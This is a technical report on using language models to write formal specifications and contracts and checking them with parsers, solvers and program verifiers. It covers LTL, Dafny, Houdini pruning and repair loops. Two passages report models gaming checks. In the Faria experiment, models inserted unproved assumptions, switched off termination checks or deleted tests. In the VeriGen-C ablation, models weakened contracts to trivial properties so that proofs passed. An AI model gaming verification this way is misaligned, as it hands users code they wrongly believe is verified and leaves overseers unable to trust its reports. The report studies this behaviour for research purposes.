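# Checking specifications written by language models with logic tools: does it reduce errors?

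## What is a formal specification, and which of its errors can logic detect?

A formal specification states what a system or program must do, in a language with a fixed grammar and a mathematical meaning. For example, the requirement "The lift doors stay closed while the lift moves" can be written in a temporal logic as G(moving → closed). Software can then search all possible runs of a lift controller's design for a violation of that formula, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody thought of trying. Engineers therefore use formal specifications mostly where failure is intolerable, in aircraft, cars and medical devices.

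Formal specifications have long been hard to write because few people know both logic and the system being specified, such as an aircraft, as Quansah and Bonnah observe in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026). Language models, the AI systems that produce text in answer to a prompt, can draft a specification from a plain sentence in seconds, but the draft may break the grammar of the logic or contradict itself. It may be a hallucinated specification, with symbols, constructs or constraints that the source text does not support. It may also have no logical faults but mean something other than what its author wanted. This report uses "checker" for any symbolic tool that gives a rule-based verdict on such a draft, from a parser to a theorem prover. Checkers detect some of these errors with certainty and cannot detect others at all. Logic determines which errors they can detect, however skilled the language model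 is.

Attempts to automate the translation are older than language models. *Working Document* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) describes a 1996 system that turned requirements in restricted English into logical expressions to expose ambiguities. Catalogues of patterns and templates followed, in which an engineer picks a form such as "P always leads to Q" and fills in the blanks. This makes the logic reliable but leaves no way to express a requirement that fits no template. *ARSENAL* (2014) translated ordinary text into temporal logic with the language-processing methods of the time and checked the result for consistency. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate piece by piece, so that a user could correct one fragment and leave the rest, and an ordinary parser checked the syntax. On 36 sentences that five experts had written to be difficult, OpenAI's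 Codex (in its 2022 version) got 44.4% right before any correction. Later systems moved from requirements to programs. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) includes two of them, Laurel and SpecGen. Laurel uses a program verifier's error messages to find where a proof lacks an assertion and has a language model supply it. SpecGen has a model write specifications for existing programs and mutates the failed attempts.

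### Requirements over time

A lift controller runs indefinitely, so requirements on it need a way of talking about time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for the verification of programs, adds this to ordinary propositional logic. Its basic symbols are atomic propositions, statements such as *moving* or *closed* that are either true or false at any given moment. A trace is an infinite sequence of moments, with a record of which propositions hold at each, so that one trace is one complete possible history of the system. To the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), LTL adds four main operators:

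- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later moment.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later moment.
- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next moment.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.

G(moving → closed) means that the doors are closed whenever the lift is moving. Operators can also be nested, so GF moving means that the lift moves infinitely often. Cosler and colleagues give an example with two processes that share a resource, G(r₀ → F g₀) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G¬(g₀ ∧ g₁), where r stands for a request and g for a grant. The formula requires the system to grant every request eventually and never to grant both processes access at once.

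Similar operators can impose different requirements. "The doors stay open until someone presses a button", written `open U pressed`, requires that someone eventually press a button. A variant called weak until doesn't require this, so it allows the doors to stay open forever. Quansah and Bonnah's system often wrote weak until instead of U.

The meaning of a formula is the set of traces that make it true. A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true, and contradictory if none does. A formula true of every trace is trivial, because it rules nothing out. (Quansah and Bonnah also call contradictions trivial.) Two formulas are semantically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same traces. For example, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a) are equivalent. They are the two bracketings of "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which Cosler and colleagues give as an example of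 a sentence whose bracketing a human must decide.

### Program contracts

The usual specification for a program that takes an input, computes something and stops is a contract. It is based on the Hoare triple, written {P} s {Q}, where P is the precondition, s is a program statement and Q is the postcondition. *Hoare Triples and Dafny*, a University of Maryland course file, defines the triple as a claim that if s starts in a state where P is true, and if it terminates, then Q is true of the final state. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the keyword `requires` marks a precondition and `ensures` marks a postcondition.

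The official Dafny tutorial shows how preconditions and postconditions interact. A method takes two integers, x and y, and returns their sum as `more` and their difference, x − y, as `less`. Its postcondition is `less < x < more`. Dafny correctly rejects this because a negative y makes the sum smaller than x. Adding the precondition `0 < y` makes the proof succeed, but Dafny must then verify that every caller passes a positive y. The caller's own proof can use only the method's postcondition, because Dafny checks calls against the called method's contract, not its body.

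Loops need a further annotation, called a loop invariant, because no tool can tell in general how many times a loop will run. The invariant is a condition that holds on entry to the loop and after every pass, and Dafny proves both. In the tutorial, a counter i increases from 0 while i < n. The invariant `0 <= i` is true but too weak to prove that i equals n at the end, because it allows i to exceed n. The invariant `0 <= i <= n` is enough.

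If a language model writes a false invariant, the verifier fails to prove it. If the invariant is true but useless, the proof of the postcondition fails. Both failures reveal the mistake, and an invariant that lets the proof succeed does no harm, however the model arrived at it. A wrong postcondition can go undetected, because the verifier checks the code against the postcondition and no step checks the postcondition itself.

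Logical contracts like these are one of several kinds of formal specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a range that starts with single tests (this input should give that output), so even a test is a formal specification, though a very partial one. Tests are followed by assertions that a program evaluates as it runs, then by logical contracts, which a verifier proves for all inputs at once, and then by special-purpose languages complete enough for a tool to generate the code from the specification.

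Temporal formulas and contracts both divide possible behaviours into those they admit and those they exclude. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract's behaviours as pairs of an input and an output. Here, a specification is correct if it admits every intended behaviour, and complete if it excludes every unintended one. Neither property is much use alone, because a trivial formula, which admits everything, is correct, and a contradictory one, which admits nothing, is complete. The literature has no settled names for these properties. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it admits every intended behaviour, whereas Dai and colleagues call it "complete" and use "sound" for a specification that admits nothing unintended.

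### What the checkers take in and return

A parser takes a string of characters and a grammar, and returns either a syntax tree or an error. In NeuroNL2LTL, the error includes where the text departed from the grammar and which symbols the grammar would have allowed there.

A type checker takes the tree and the declarations, which list the available names and the type of each. It either approves the tree or reports where a name is unknown or a value has the wrong type. The condition `0 <= y` passes if y is an integer and fails if y is a list. LTL has almost no types, since every proposition is true or false, but a similar check can compare the names in a formula with a list of permitted propositions. In Quansah and Bonnah's data, every requirement comes with such a list and a plain-language description of each proposition, such as "lane departure detected".

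A satisfiability checker looks for a single behaviour that makes a formula, or every formula in a set, true. It usually returns either SAT, with a trace that satisfies the formulas, or UNSAT, with an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the formulas that is already contradictory and so helps to locate the conflict (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026, *LTLGUARD*). For LTL, a common method converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy the formula, and then tests whether the automaton accepts any trace.

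The same satisfiability check detects a contradiction when applied to a formula φ, and triviality when applied to ¬φ, since φ is true on every trace exactly when ¬φ is true on none. It can also compare φ with a second formula ψ by testing φ ∧ ¬ψ and ¬φ ∧ ψ. If both are unsatisfiable, the two formulas are equivalent; if not, the solver returns a trace on which they differ. These answers are exact but can be slow to compute, because LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. In practice, the running time may rise steeply with the length of the formula.

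An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same kind of work for formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. Given a set of constraints, it returns values that satisfy all of them or reports that none exist, though on hard problems it may give no definite answer. The best-known SMT solver is probably Z3.

A model checker needs a model of the system, made up of states and the transitions between them, as well as a formula. It returns "true" if every run of the model satisfies the formula, and otherwise a counterexample. In a University of Cambridge lecture, the model checker NuSMV checks the formula G(¬request → F request), which means that whenever there is no request, there will eventually be one. NuSMV reports that the formula is false and prints a counterexample, an endless loop in which nobody makes a request. Rozier and Vardi's *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic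 Satisfiability Checking* uses a model checker to check whether a formula φ is satisfiable. The checker is given a model that allows every possible trace, together with the formula ¬φ, so any counterexample is a trace that satisfies φ.

A program verifier takes a program with its contract and tries to prove that every execution that meets the precondition also meets the postcondition. Dafny uses Z3 to check the resulting logical formulas. According to the Dafny tutorial, verification errors occur mainly because the code and the specification disagree, or because they agree but the tool could not find the proof. A failed verification is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than an UNSAT result from an LTL checker. A successful verification proves that the code matches the annotations, but the tutorial adds the condition "assuming they are correct, of course!"

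### One requirement, many ways to get it wrong

Suppose a language model receives the sentence about the lift doors and two declared propositions, *moving* and *closed*. The right answer is G(moving → closed).

The parser rejects the formula if the model leaves off the last bracket, but accepts it if the model leaves off both. Because G binds more tightly than the arrow, G moving → closed means that if the lift moves forever, the doors are closed at the start. Any lift that stops even once satisfies this formula, whatever position its doors are in. Misplaced scope of this kind was the most common error among the wrong formulas that passed Quansah and Bonnah's checks.

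A language model may invent a symbol, as in G(moving → locked), where *locked* is not on the declared list. The grammar allows any name, and the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, so only a comparison with the list detects the error. Quansah and Bonnah report that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all 2024 models, failed mainly in this way, using names that did not match the given list or propositions that nobody had defined. The comparison cannot detect a wrong symbol that is on the list. If the list also contains *pressed*, for the call button, G(moving → pressed) passes.

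Requirements that seem contradictory can be satisfiable together. Given G(moving → closed) and G(moving → ¬closed), a satisfiability checker returns SAT, with a trace in which the lift never moves. The set becomes unsatisfiable only when a third requirement, F moving, obliges the lift to move at some point. The core then contains all three formulas, since any two of them can be true together. Even specialists overlook this. Rozier and Vardi describe "always (b₁ → eventually b₂)" as unsatisfiable when b₂ is a contradiction, but the formula is true of any trace on which b₁ never happens.

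An UNSAT verdict also doesn't identify the source of the error. Requirements can be inconsistent before anyone translates them, so *ARSENAL* attributes an unsatisfiable result to errors in either the specification or the translation step. If the requirements were already inconsistent, a correct translation reproduces the contradiction.

A trivial version would be G(moving → (closed ∨ ¬closed)). It looks like a safety requirement, but every lift satisfies it, including one that travels with its doors open. The solver detects that the formula is trivial by finding that its negation is unsatisfiable.

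The lift that never moves is an example of vacuity, in which a formula passes a check without constraining the behaviour of interest. Researchers first met vacuity in model checking. The standard example, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, is "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system in which nobody sends requests. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) gives a precise test: a subformula does not affect the result in a given system if the system still satisfies the whole formula whatever replaces the subformula. That test requires a system, but the definition in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* does not. It calls a specification inherently vacuous if it can be mutated into a simpler equivalent specification. The lift pair meets this definition because it is equivalent to G ¬moving, which does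 not mention the doors. *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) proposes a cruder precaution for a probabilistic temporal logic, which is to ask the solver for a very small system that satisfies the specification and have an engineer look at it. This would probably expose the error in the lift specification, since a lift that never moves is a very small system.

Logic can also detect requirements that no system can guarantee. The formula G(moving ↔ X pressed) requires the lift to move exactly when a passenger will press the button at the next moment. Some traces satisfy it by luck, but no controller can guarantee it without foreseeing what passengers will do. Realizability checking detects this defect by testing whether some system could meet the requirements whatever its environment does. Rozier and Vardi describe it as stronger than satisfiability checking and as requiring a great deal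 of computation.

Reversing the arrow gives G(closed → moving), which means that whenever the doors are closed, the lift moves. The lift and doors have four joint states, and the intended formula forbids one of them, moving with the doors open. The reversed formula permits that state and instead forbids a harmless one, standing still with the doors closed. It is therefore neither correct nor complete. Yet it parses, uses only declared symbols, is satisfiable, non-trivial and realizable, and no part of it is idle. The error can't be detected from the formula alone, because a formula of the same form could be right for another machine, such as a fan that must run whenever its cover is shut.

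Contracts fail in similar ways. In the Dafny tutorial, the method `Abs`, which should return the absolute value of x, starts out with the postcondition `0 <= y`. Every absolute value meets this condition, but so does the output of a program whose whole body is `y := 0`, or of one that always returns 7, so Dafny would accept either program. The tutorial fixes this by adding two clauses, which require y to equal x when x is not negative and −x when it is. It is just as easy to make a contract too strict. If someone writes `0 < y` instead of `0 <= y` and requires y to be either x or −x, no output is acceptable for x = 0, and the verifier rejects the correct program. The most misleading error is a precondition that can never hold, such as `x < 0 && 0 < x`, because it permits no inputs and every program therefore satisfies the contract.

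Lahiri cites a similar, realistic case of a weak postcondition in a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a method returning the common elements of two arrays. It requires every element of the result to appear in both inputs and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it because nothing requires the common elements to be in the result. The model wrote "if … then" where it should have written "if and only if".

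Constraints for an SMT solver can have the same kind of omission. In *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) have a language model formalize the problem of finding a meeting day. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex only on Tuesday or Thursday. The first version of the constraints records which days each person may be free but omits that they are busy on the others. The solver Z3 would find these constraints satisfiable and could return Wednesday, when only Emma is free.

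The table pairs these errors with the checks that detect them. The last column lists what a check needs in addition to the specification.

| Error | Example | Check that detects it | Further input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed text | G(moving → closed | Parser | The grammar |
| Invented symbol | G(moving → locked) | Type checker or name check | List of declared symbols |
| Wrong type | `0 <= y` where y is a list | Type checker | Declarations |
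| Contradiction | G(moving → closed), G(moving → ¬closed), F moving | Satisfiability checker or SMT solver | None |
| Triviality | G(moving → (closed ∨ ¬closed)) | The same solver, applied to the negation | None |
| Idle part of a formula | G(moving → closed) ∧ G(moving → ¬closed) | Inherent vacuity check | None |
| Condition that never arises in the system | G(moving → closed) for a lift that never moves | Model checker with vacuity check | Model of the system |
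| Impossible precondition | `x < 0 && 0 < x` | SMT solver, applied to the precondition | None |
| Requirement that no controller can meet | G(moving ↔ X pressed) | Realizability checker | Which symbols the system controls |
| False or useless loop invariant | `0 <= i < n` after the last pass | Program verifier | The program and its postcondition |
| Reversed implication | G(closed → moving) | None on the formula alone | A formal stand-in for the intention |
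| Wrong scope or operator | G moving → closed | None on the formula alone | A formal stand-in for the intention |
| Wrong symbol from the declared list | G(moving → pressed) | None on the formula alone | A formal stand-in for the intention |
| Missing condition | `0 <= y` for the absolute value | None on the contract alone | A formal stand-in for the intention |

### Why the intention lies outside the checker

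The errors in the last four rows have a common cause, and better solvers would not remove it. The argument is short:

1. A checker compares formal objects with one another.
2. What the author of a requirement intends is not a formal object.
3. So a checker can detect a wrong meaning only if someone supplies another formal object to stand in for the intention.

A parser checks a string against a grammar, a model checker checks a formula against a model, and a verifier checks a program against a contract. None of them takes the English sentence or the intention behind it as input. A model checker can therefore output "yes" when a faulty system satisfies a faulty specification, a familiar problem that *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* describes.

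Authors who otherwise differ agree that the user's intention is not a formal object. To define a correct formalization, Dai and colleagues suppose that an informal requirement has an exact meaning, which is the set of behaviours the user has in mind. A formalization is correct if it has the same set. But they add that no tool can check this equality automatically, because only the user knows the intended set. Lahiri writes that specification correctness has no oracle except the user. Andresel and colleagues say they keep a human in the process because there is no authoritative ground truth.

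The user may not have an exact set in mind, and until someone decides on one, there is nothing definite for a formula to match. Andresel and colleagues find at least three readings of "every request is followed by a grant": the grant comes in the same step, G(r → g), in the next step, G(r → X g), or at some strictly later time, G(r → XF g). Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this may mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4.

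*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes a hypothetical oracle that converts a description into the formal specification that best matches it. According to the paper, even this specification would probably allow some programs the user would reject, because the description leaves out requirements the user had but did not write down. Comparing the description with the specification cannot recover those requirements, since they are missing from both.

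Checkers can detect some wrong meanings with only a very weak stand-in for what the writer intended. Rozier and Vardi hold that a property which is unsatisfiable or always true must be due to an error. The solver establishes only that the property admits no traces or all of them. Calling this an error requires the further assumption that nobody means to require the impossible or to require nothing. That assumption is very safe, and it holds for lifts, aircraft and sorting routines alike. But because it is true of practically every intention, it can't distinguish one intention from another. It therefore can't show that a reversed implication is wrong, since someone could intend the resulting formula.

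Asking a language model whether the formula matches the sentence does not help either. Unlike a solver, the model can process both, but its answer depends on its own interpretation of the sentence, which is open to the same misreadings as the translation. The answer therefore lacks the certainty that makes a logic checker attractive.

What remains is to supply a stand-in. Four kinds recur in the literature, and each would expose the reversed lift formula:

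- Tests. An engineer marks a trace in which the lift moves with open doors as forbidden. The reversed formula admits it.
- A reference specification. If an expert has already written G(moving → closed), an equivalence check returns a trace on which the two formulas differ.
- A second translation. Another model, or the same model working in a different notation, formalizes the sentence independently, and a solver compares the results.
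- A reviewed domain model, that is, a set of formal facts about lifts that engineers have approved. One of them might be that a lift sometimes stands still with its doors closed, F(closed ∧ ¬moving). Together with the reversed formula this is unsatisfiable, and the error that no solver could find now appears as an ordinary contradiction.

The Dafny tutorial has a similar stand-in for the absolute-value method, a short test method that calls `Abs(3)` and asserts that the result is 3. Dafny cannot prove the assertion, even though the body of `Abs` is correct, because the contract guarantees only `0 <= y`. The failed proof points the programmer to the postcondition. If the same person had written an assertion as weak as the contract, such as `0 <= v` for the returned value `v`, Dafny would have proved it and the check would not have exposed the weak postcondition.

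## How does a loop of proposing, checking and repairing work?

When a verifier rejects a contract, it usually reports which clause it could not prove. A system can then delete the clause, change it or ask the language model for a better one, and run the verifier again. Most systems that write specifications for program code work this way, and similar loops repair temporal formulas using a satisfiability checker instead of a verifier. The loop can work even when the model is often wrong, because the final contract includes only clauses that the verifier has proved against the code.

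### From a program to a checked contract

AutoSpec, a system for C programs, runs a simple version of the loop. *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a bubble sort of 5,000 integers. The user supplies the program and a target, here the assertion that after sorting no element is larger than the next one. To prove the target, the verifier, Frama-C, needs a contract for every function involved and an invariant for every loop. AutoSpec has to write all of these in ACSL, a specification language for C whose `requires` and `ensures` clauses work much as they do in Dafny.

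AutoSpec first splits the program into a graph that records which function calls which, with each loop as a separate node. It then works upwards from the bottom, starting with `swap`, then the inner loop, the outer loop, `bubbleSort` and finally `main`. At each step, it gives the model one piece of code and the finished contracts of whatever that piece calls. This order fails when two functions call each other, because neither is at the bottom. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating each group of mutually dependent functions as a single unit.

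Next, the model proposes clauses. AutoSpec puts a placeholder in the code and prompts the model to fill it. SpecGen instead has the model write out the whole program again with annotations added. According to Ma and colleagues, the model occasionally changes the code while doing this, which makes some of the targets invalid.

Frama-C parses and type-checks the new clauses before it proves anything. If a clause causes an error, AutoSpec drops it and continues with the rest. Many drafts can fail at this stage. In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang and Sun (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to write a C function and its ACSL contract in a single call for each of 164 benchmark tasks. Of the results, 142 failed to parse or type-check.

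The verifier then turns the annotated code into proof obligations, which are formulas that must all be true for the code to meet its contract, and passes them to solvers such as Z3 with a time limit. AutoSpec checks a function's contract immediately. For nested loops, it waits until it has clauses for the outermost loop, because an inner invariant often involves variables that the outer loop controls.

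Interpreting a failed check is harder than detecting it, because a true clause can also fail if a supporting clause is missing or the solver runs out of time. Wang and Sun illustrate this with three versions of a function that returns the first position of a value x in an array. One version moves a pointer through the array. Its code is correct, but Frama-C proves only 10 of 19 obligations because it would have to reconstruct positions from pointer arithmetic. Another uses an ordinary index but lacks the invariant that no element before the recorded position equals x, and one of its 22 obligations remains unproved. The version that passes stores the position in a named variable that the invariants refer to.

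When a clause fails the check, the system can delete it, which takes the least computation and doesn't require calling the model. SpecGen instead mutates the clause, also without calling the model. Ma and colleagues measured 587 verifier calls per file in SpecGen, but only six model calls. Other systems send the clause and the error message back to the model.

The loop stops when the verifier proves the target or the budget runs out. AutoSpec allows five rounds. It keeps the proved clauses from each round and asks the model for more. On bubble sort it succeeded in three runs out of five, each time after two or three rounds. If the budget runs out, it is hard to tell whether the code contradicts the target, the model missed a clause, or the solver is too weak. After a success, AutoSpec can delete clauses one at a time for as long as the target still verifies.

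### Pruning with Houdini

Deleting whatever the verifier refutes is a technique older than language models. Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published it in 2001 under the name Houdini, as an assistant for annotating Java programs. Houdini takes a pile of candidate clauses, however unreliable their source, and returns those that the verifier can prove together:

```
H := all candidate clauses
repeat
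    insert H into the program and run the verifier
    R := the clauses in H that the verifier does not prove
    H := H without R
until R is empty
return H
```

When the verifier checks that a pass preserves a loop invariant, it may assume that all of H held before the pass. Take a loop that adds up an array `a` of length `n`:

```
i := 0;  s := 0;
while i < n {
    s := s + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
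}
```

At the end, `s` should equal the sum of all n elements. Suppose a language model proposes four invariants, two of which assume that the array has no negative numbers.

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `0 <= i <= n` | proved | proved | proved |
| B: `s` is the sum of the first `i` elements | proved | proved | proved |
| C: no element of `a` is negative | refuted | | |
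| D: `s >= 0` | proved | refuted | |

C fails in round 1 because nothing in the program rules out an array such as [−3]. D passes that round only because C is still assumed. If `s` and the next element are both non-negative, so is their sum. In round 2, with C removed, the verifier finds that [−3] takes `s` from 0 to −3, so D fails too. A and B pass round 3 without C or D. When the program's loop ends, `i` equals `n`, so B implies the target.

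The surviving clauses are consistent with the code because, in the last round, the verifier proved each of them using only the surviving clauses as assumptions. If the solver finds every proof that exists, the result is also the largest set of candidates that can be proved this way. Suppose every clause in some subset of the candidates can be proved by assuming only that subset. While the subset is still in H, the verifier can assume at least those clauses, so it proves each of them again and Houdini removes none of them. The result therefore includes every such subset. In practice, the solver sometimes runs out of time, and Houdini then discards a true clause. The procedure always ends because each round except the last removes at least one candidate.

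The surviving set may still be weak, because Houdini cannot add candidates. If the model had not proposed B, Houdini would have returned A alone, which is true of the loop but does not constrain `s`. If every candidate is bad, Houdini returns the empty set.

Pruning also works badly if the model joins its clauses with "and". The verifier would reject "A and B and C and D" as a whole, so the two good clauses would be discarded along with the bad ones. To avoid this, VerIbmc, the system presented in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026), splits each proposal into its smallest parts, tests them separately and recombines the ones that pass.

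Candidate preconditions need particular care because the verifier assumes them when it checks the function's body. Only a caller that fails to guarantee a precondition can refute it, so any precondition passes if the program never calls the function. The array [−3] also shows that deleting a refuted candidate is not always the right repair. If the array holds prices, it is better to make C a precondition, so that callers must supply an array without negative numbers. The counterexample is the same in both cases, so the verifier cannot determine which repair the programmer would want.

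### What the feedback is worth

The most direct test of feedback gives a model the same number of attempts with and without it. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed the annotations from 110 Dafny programs and asked models to restore them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.8% of the programs with five fresh attempts, and 90.0% with one fresh attempt and four repairs, each based on the verifier's error messages. For GPT-4, a 2023 model, the figures were 29.1% and 30.9%, so the benefit depends on the model's ability to use the messages. The repair prompt also contained a list of common fixes, so the error messages may not account for all of the improvement.

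Much of this gain probably comes from helping the solver complete proofs, not from correcting what the specifications mean. More than half of the programs needed proof helpers, which are extra assertions or lemmas that lead the solver to a proof it would otherwise miss. The helpers a solver will need are hard to predict, but the error messages show where the proof failed. A model can also respond to these messages by trying to bypass the check. Faria and colleagues had to forbid the model from inserting unproved assumptions, switching off the termination check or deleting the tests.

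The table sets this experiment beside others that removed some form of feedback. In each case "success" means something different.

| Experiment and model | What counted as success | With feedback | Without | What the comparison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faria and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Dafny proves the program and its test assertions | 90.0% | 51.8% | Error messages and repair prompt |
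| Faria and colleagues, GPT-4 | The same | 30.9% | 29.1% | The same |
| VerIbmc, Llama-3.1-8B | The verifier proves the program with the invariant | 342 problems | 307 problems | Invariants found by symbolic search, and testing in parts |
| SpecSyn, GPT-5 | Share of expert clauses matched | 75.9% | 63.3% | Refinement stage |
| VeriGen-C, GPT-5.4 | Frama-C proves the code | 61 of 70 | 58 of 70 | Diagnosis of the failure |
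| VeriGen-C, GPT-5.4 | The same, and the contract reflects the requirement | 56 of 70 | 9 of 70 | Diagnosis of the failure |

AutoSpec gives the model very little feedback. It keeps the clauses that the verifier accepts, and in the next round the model sees them and adds more. With GPT-3.5, AutoSpec proved the targets of 199 out of 251 C programs (79%). Most of these programs contain only loops and need only invariants. Of the 51 programs that also needed preconditions and postconditions, it succeeded with 31, usually in the first round. Wen and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and found that splitting the program and working upwards through it mattered most. *Formally Specifying the Intended Behavior of the Program* (Wen, Junjie and colleagues, July 2026) presents a successor, AutoSpec+. Its verifier checks whether each candidate is legal, whether it is true of the code and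 whether the set is enough for the proof, and the system can repair failed candidates as well as reject them.

Ma and colleagues, some of whom had also built SpecGen, retested the older systems with GPT-5 on 50 C files averaging 456 lines. They counted an expert's clause as matched if Frama-C could prove it equivalent to the generated clauses at the same place in the code. AutoSpec matched 16% of the expert clauses, SpecGen 60% and their own SpecSyn 76%. On a separate set of 1,421 targets, AutoSpec proved 259, SpecGen 475 and SpecSyn 1,022. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, proved 883 when it could run Frama-C freely. A capable agent with access to the verifier thus did better than the specialised loops of a few years ago, and much of SpecSyn's lead over those loops may come from free interaction with the verifier rather than from its special design.

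SpecSyn's main innovation is a second kind of feedback, for clauses that are true but weak. After the verifier accepts a set of clauses, SpecSyn makes small changes to the program that alter what it does, and runs the verifier on each altered version. In the summing loop, for example, it might replace `s + a[i]` with `s - a[i]`. Clause A is still true of the altered version, but clause B is false. If fewer than 75% of the altered versions fail verification, SpecSyn shows the model one that passed and asks for a clause that distinguishes it from the original.

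Without the refinement stage, the share of expert clauses matched fell from 75.9% to 63.3%, and the share of generated clauses that were correct fell from 96.7% to 85.3%. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to repair and strengthening together, so the figures do not show how much the altered programs contribute. SpecSyn is also slow, taking almost two hours per file compared with ten minutes for AutoSpec. It measures strength against the code as written, so if the code contains a bug, a stronger contract describes the bug more precisely.

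VeriGen-C, the system of Wang and Sun, starts from a requirement in plain language and generates the code and its contract together. The loop can therefore fail in a new way, because when a proof does not go through, the system can weaken the contract to make the proof easier. To guard against this, the system diagnoses each failure before repairing anything. If annotations are malformed or obligations remain unproved, it repairs only the specification. It may rewrite the code as well only after two such repairs have failed and the evidence suggests that the code's structure is blocking the proof.

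Their success criterion requires Frama-C to prove the code and a separate check, which combines fixed rules with a language model, to find that the contract contains something specific to the task. A contract that covers only one branch of the requirement can pass, so a successful result may still have an incomplete specification. An expert judged the 298 proved results without seeing the check's decisions and agreed with them on 290.

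On FM-Bench, a set of 70 function descriptions, the full system produced 61 proved programs, of which 56 also passed the second check. Wang and Sun then removed the diagnosis and let the model rewrite code and contract together after every failure. This version still produced 58 proved programs, but only 9 of them reflected the requirement. In 46 of the 58, the model had reduced the contract to general properties such as valid memory access or the range of the result. The pattern was the same but weaker on the other two benchmarks. On the 164-task benchmark, proved programs fell from 95 to 80, while those that also reflected the requirement fell from 73 to 39.

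This is the clearest evidence in the group that a verifier's verdict alone is a poor guide for repair. A loop that is allowed to change the specification will tend to drift towards whatever is easiest to prove, and the acceptance rate does not show that the specification has become weaker. In AutoSpec, the user's target limits this drift because the loop cannot change it and an empty contract cannot prove it. Test assertions served the same purpose in Faria and colleagues' experiment. In seven failed attempts, Dafny verified the method body but the tests failed because the postconditions were weak or missing.

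### Tool output in the prompt, and code with bugs

Symbolic tools can also help before the model writes anything. George Granberry, Wolfgang Ahrendt and Moa Johansson studied this with two tools for C. PathCrawler generates inputs that cover the different execution paths of a program, runs them and records the outputs. EVA estimates the values that each variable can take and raises an alarm where a runtime error, such as an integer overflow, is possible. They added the output of one tool or the other to the prompt for 55 C programs. *Specify What?* (2024) used GPT-4, and *Seeking Specifications* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers counted and read the annotations that the models wrote but did not score them against a reference, so the studies show how the annotations changed but not how many became correct.

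With DeepSeek-R1, the prompts without tool output produced the most annotations, about 20% more than the others. PathCrawler's examples led to more abstract postconditions. For example, one program adds 1 to its result for each of five conditions that its input meets. The model copied the five conditions into the contract when it had no examples. When it was given examples, it instead described the result for each range of inputs, which is equivalent but much easier to check by eye.

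Having only a few examples could mislead the models. For one program, PathCrawler produced only two test cases, with inputs of 0 and 1, and GPT-4 wrote a precondition that allowed no other values. Another program doubles any full stop that begins a line. The only relevant example had a full stop at the start of the text, and DeepSeek-R1 specified the change only for that position.

The model turned EVA's alarms into preconditions that exclude the dangerous inputs. Where the program doubles an integer x, for instance, it limited x to the range in which doubling cannot overflow. But the alarms also led it to specify less of what the code was meant to do. For a function that classifies triangles, DeepSeek-R1 without EVA specified exactly which side lengths give which class. With EVA's report, it added protection against overflow but otherwise specified only that the result would be 1, 2, 3 or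 4. Tool output that covers only one aspect of a program can therefore make the rest of the specification weaker.

Both studies also tested what a model does when the code contains a bug. In 2024, Granberry and colleagues inserted typing errors into eight programs. GPT-4 usually ignored the error and specified what the program was evidently meant to do, so the specification didn't match the code. Adding the tools' output made little difference.

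Granberry and colleagues wrote 50 new programs for DeepSeek-R1 and tested each with and without a bug, and with and without meaningful function names. The model failed to recognize a program's purpose only three times in nearly 600 attempts. It noticed the bug in 110 of 150 attempts when the function names were meaningful, and did no worse without them. Yet in every reasoning trace they examined, it decided to annotate the code as given. For example, one program, which tests whether a word reads the same backwards, started its comparison one place beyond the last letter. The model identified this error but still specified the faulty behaviour. When the prompt mentioned that the code might contain bugs and asked for the intended behaviour, the specifications followed the intention more closely. The researchers write in their introduction that the model almost always targeted the intended behaviour,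 but their detailed results support this only for the revised prompt.

If the model specifies what the buggy program does, the verifier accepts the contract, and the bug becomes part of the program's official description. If it specifies what the program was meant to do, the verifier rejects the clause, which warns the programmer of the bug. But a loop that prunes will delete the rejected clause and continue. Suppose the summing loop contained `s - a[i]` by mistake. Clause B would fail, Houdini would remove it, and the remaining clause A would be true of the faulty program. A system meant for finding bugs should therefore show the user the clauses it has deleted.

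### Programs made of several functions

On small, local tasks, models have improved quickly. In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) had models fill in missing hints, such as invariants and assertions, in more than 750 Dafny programs. The best model succeeded on 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a later run of the same benchmark in which the best single model reached about 89%.

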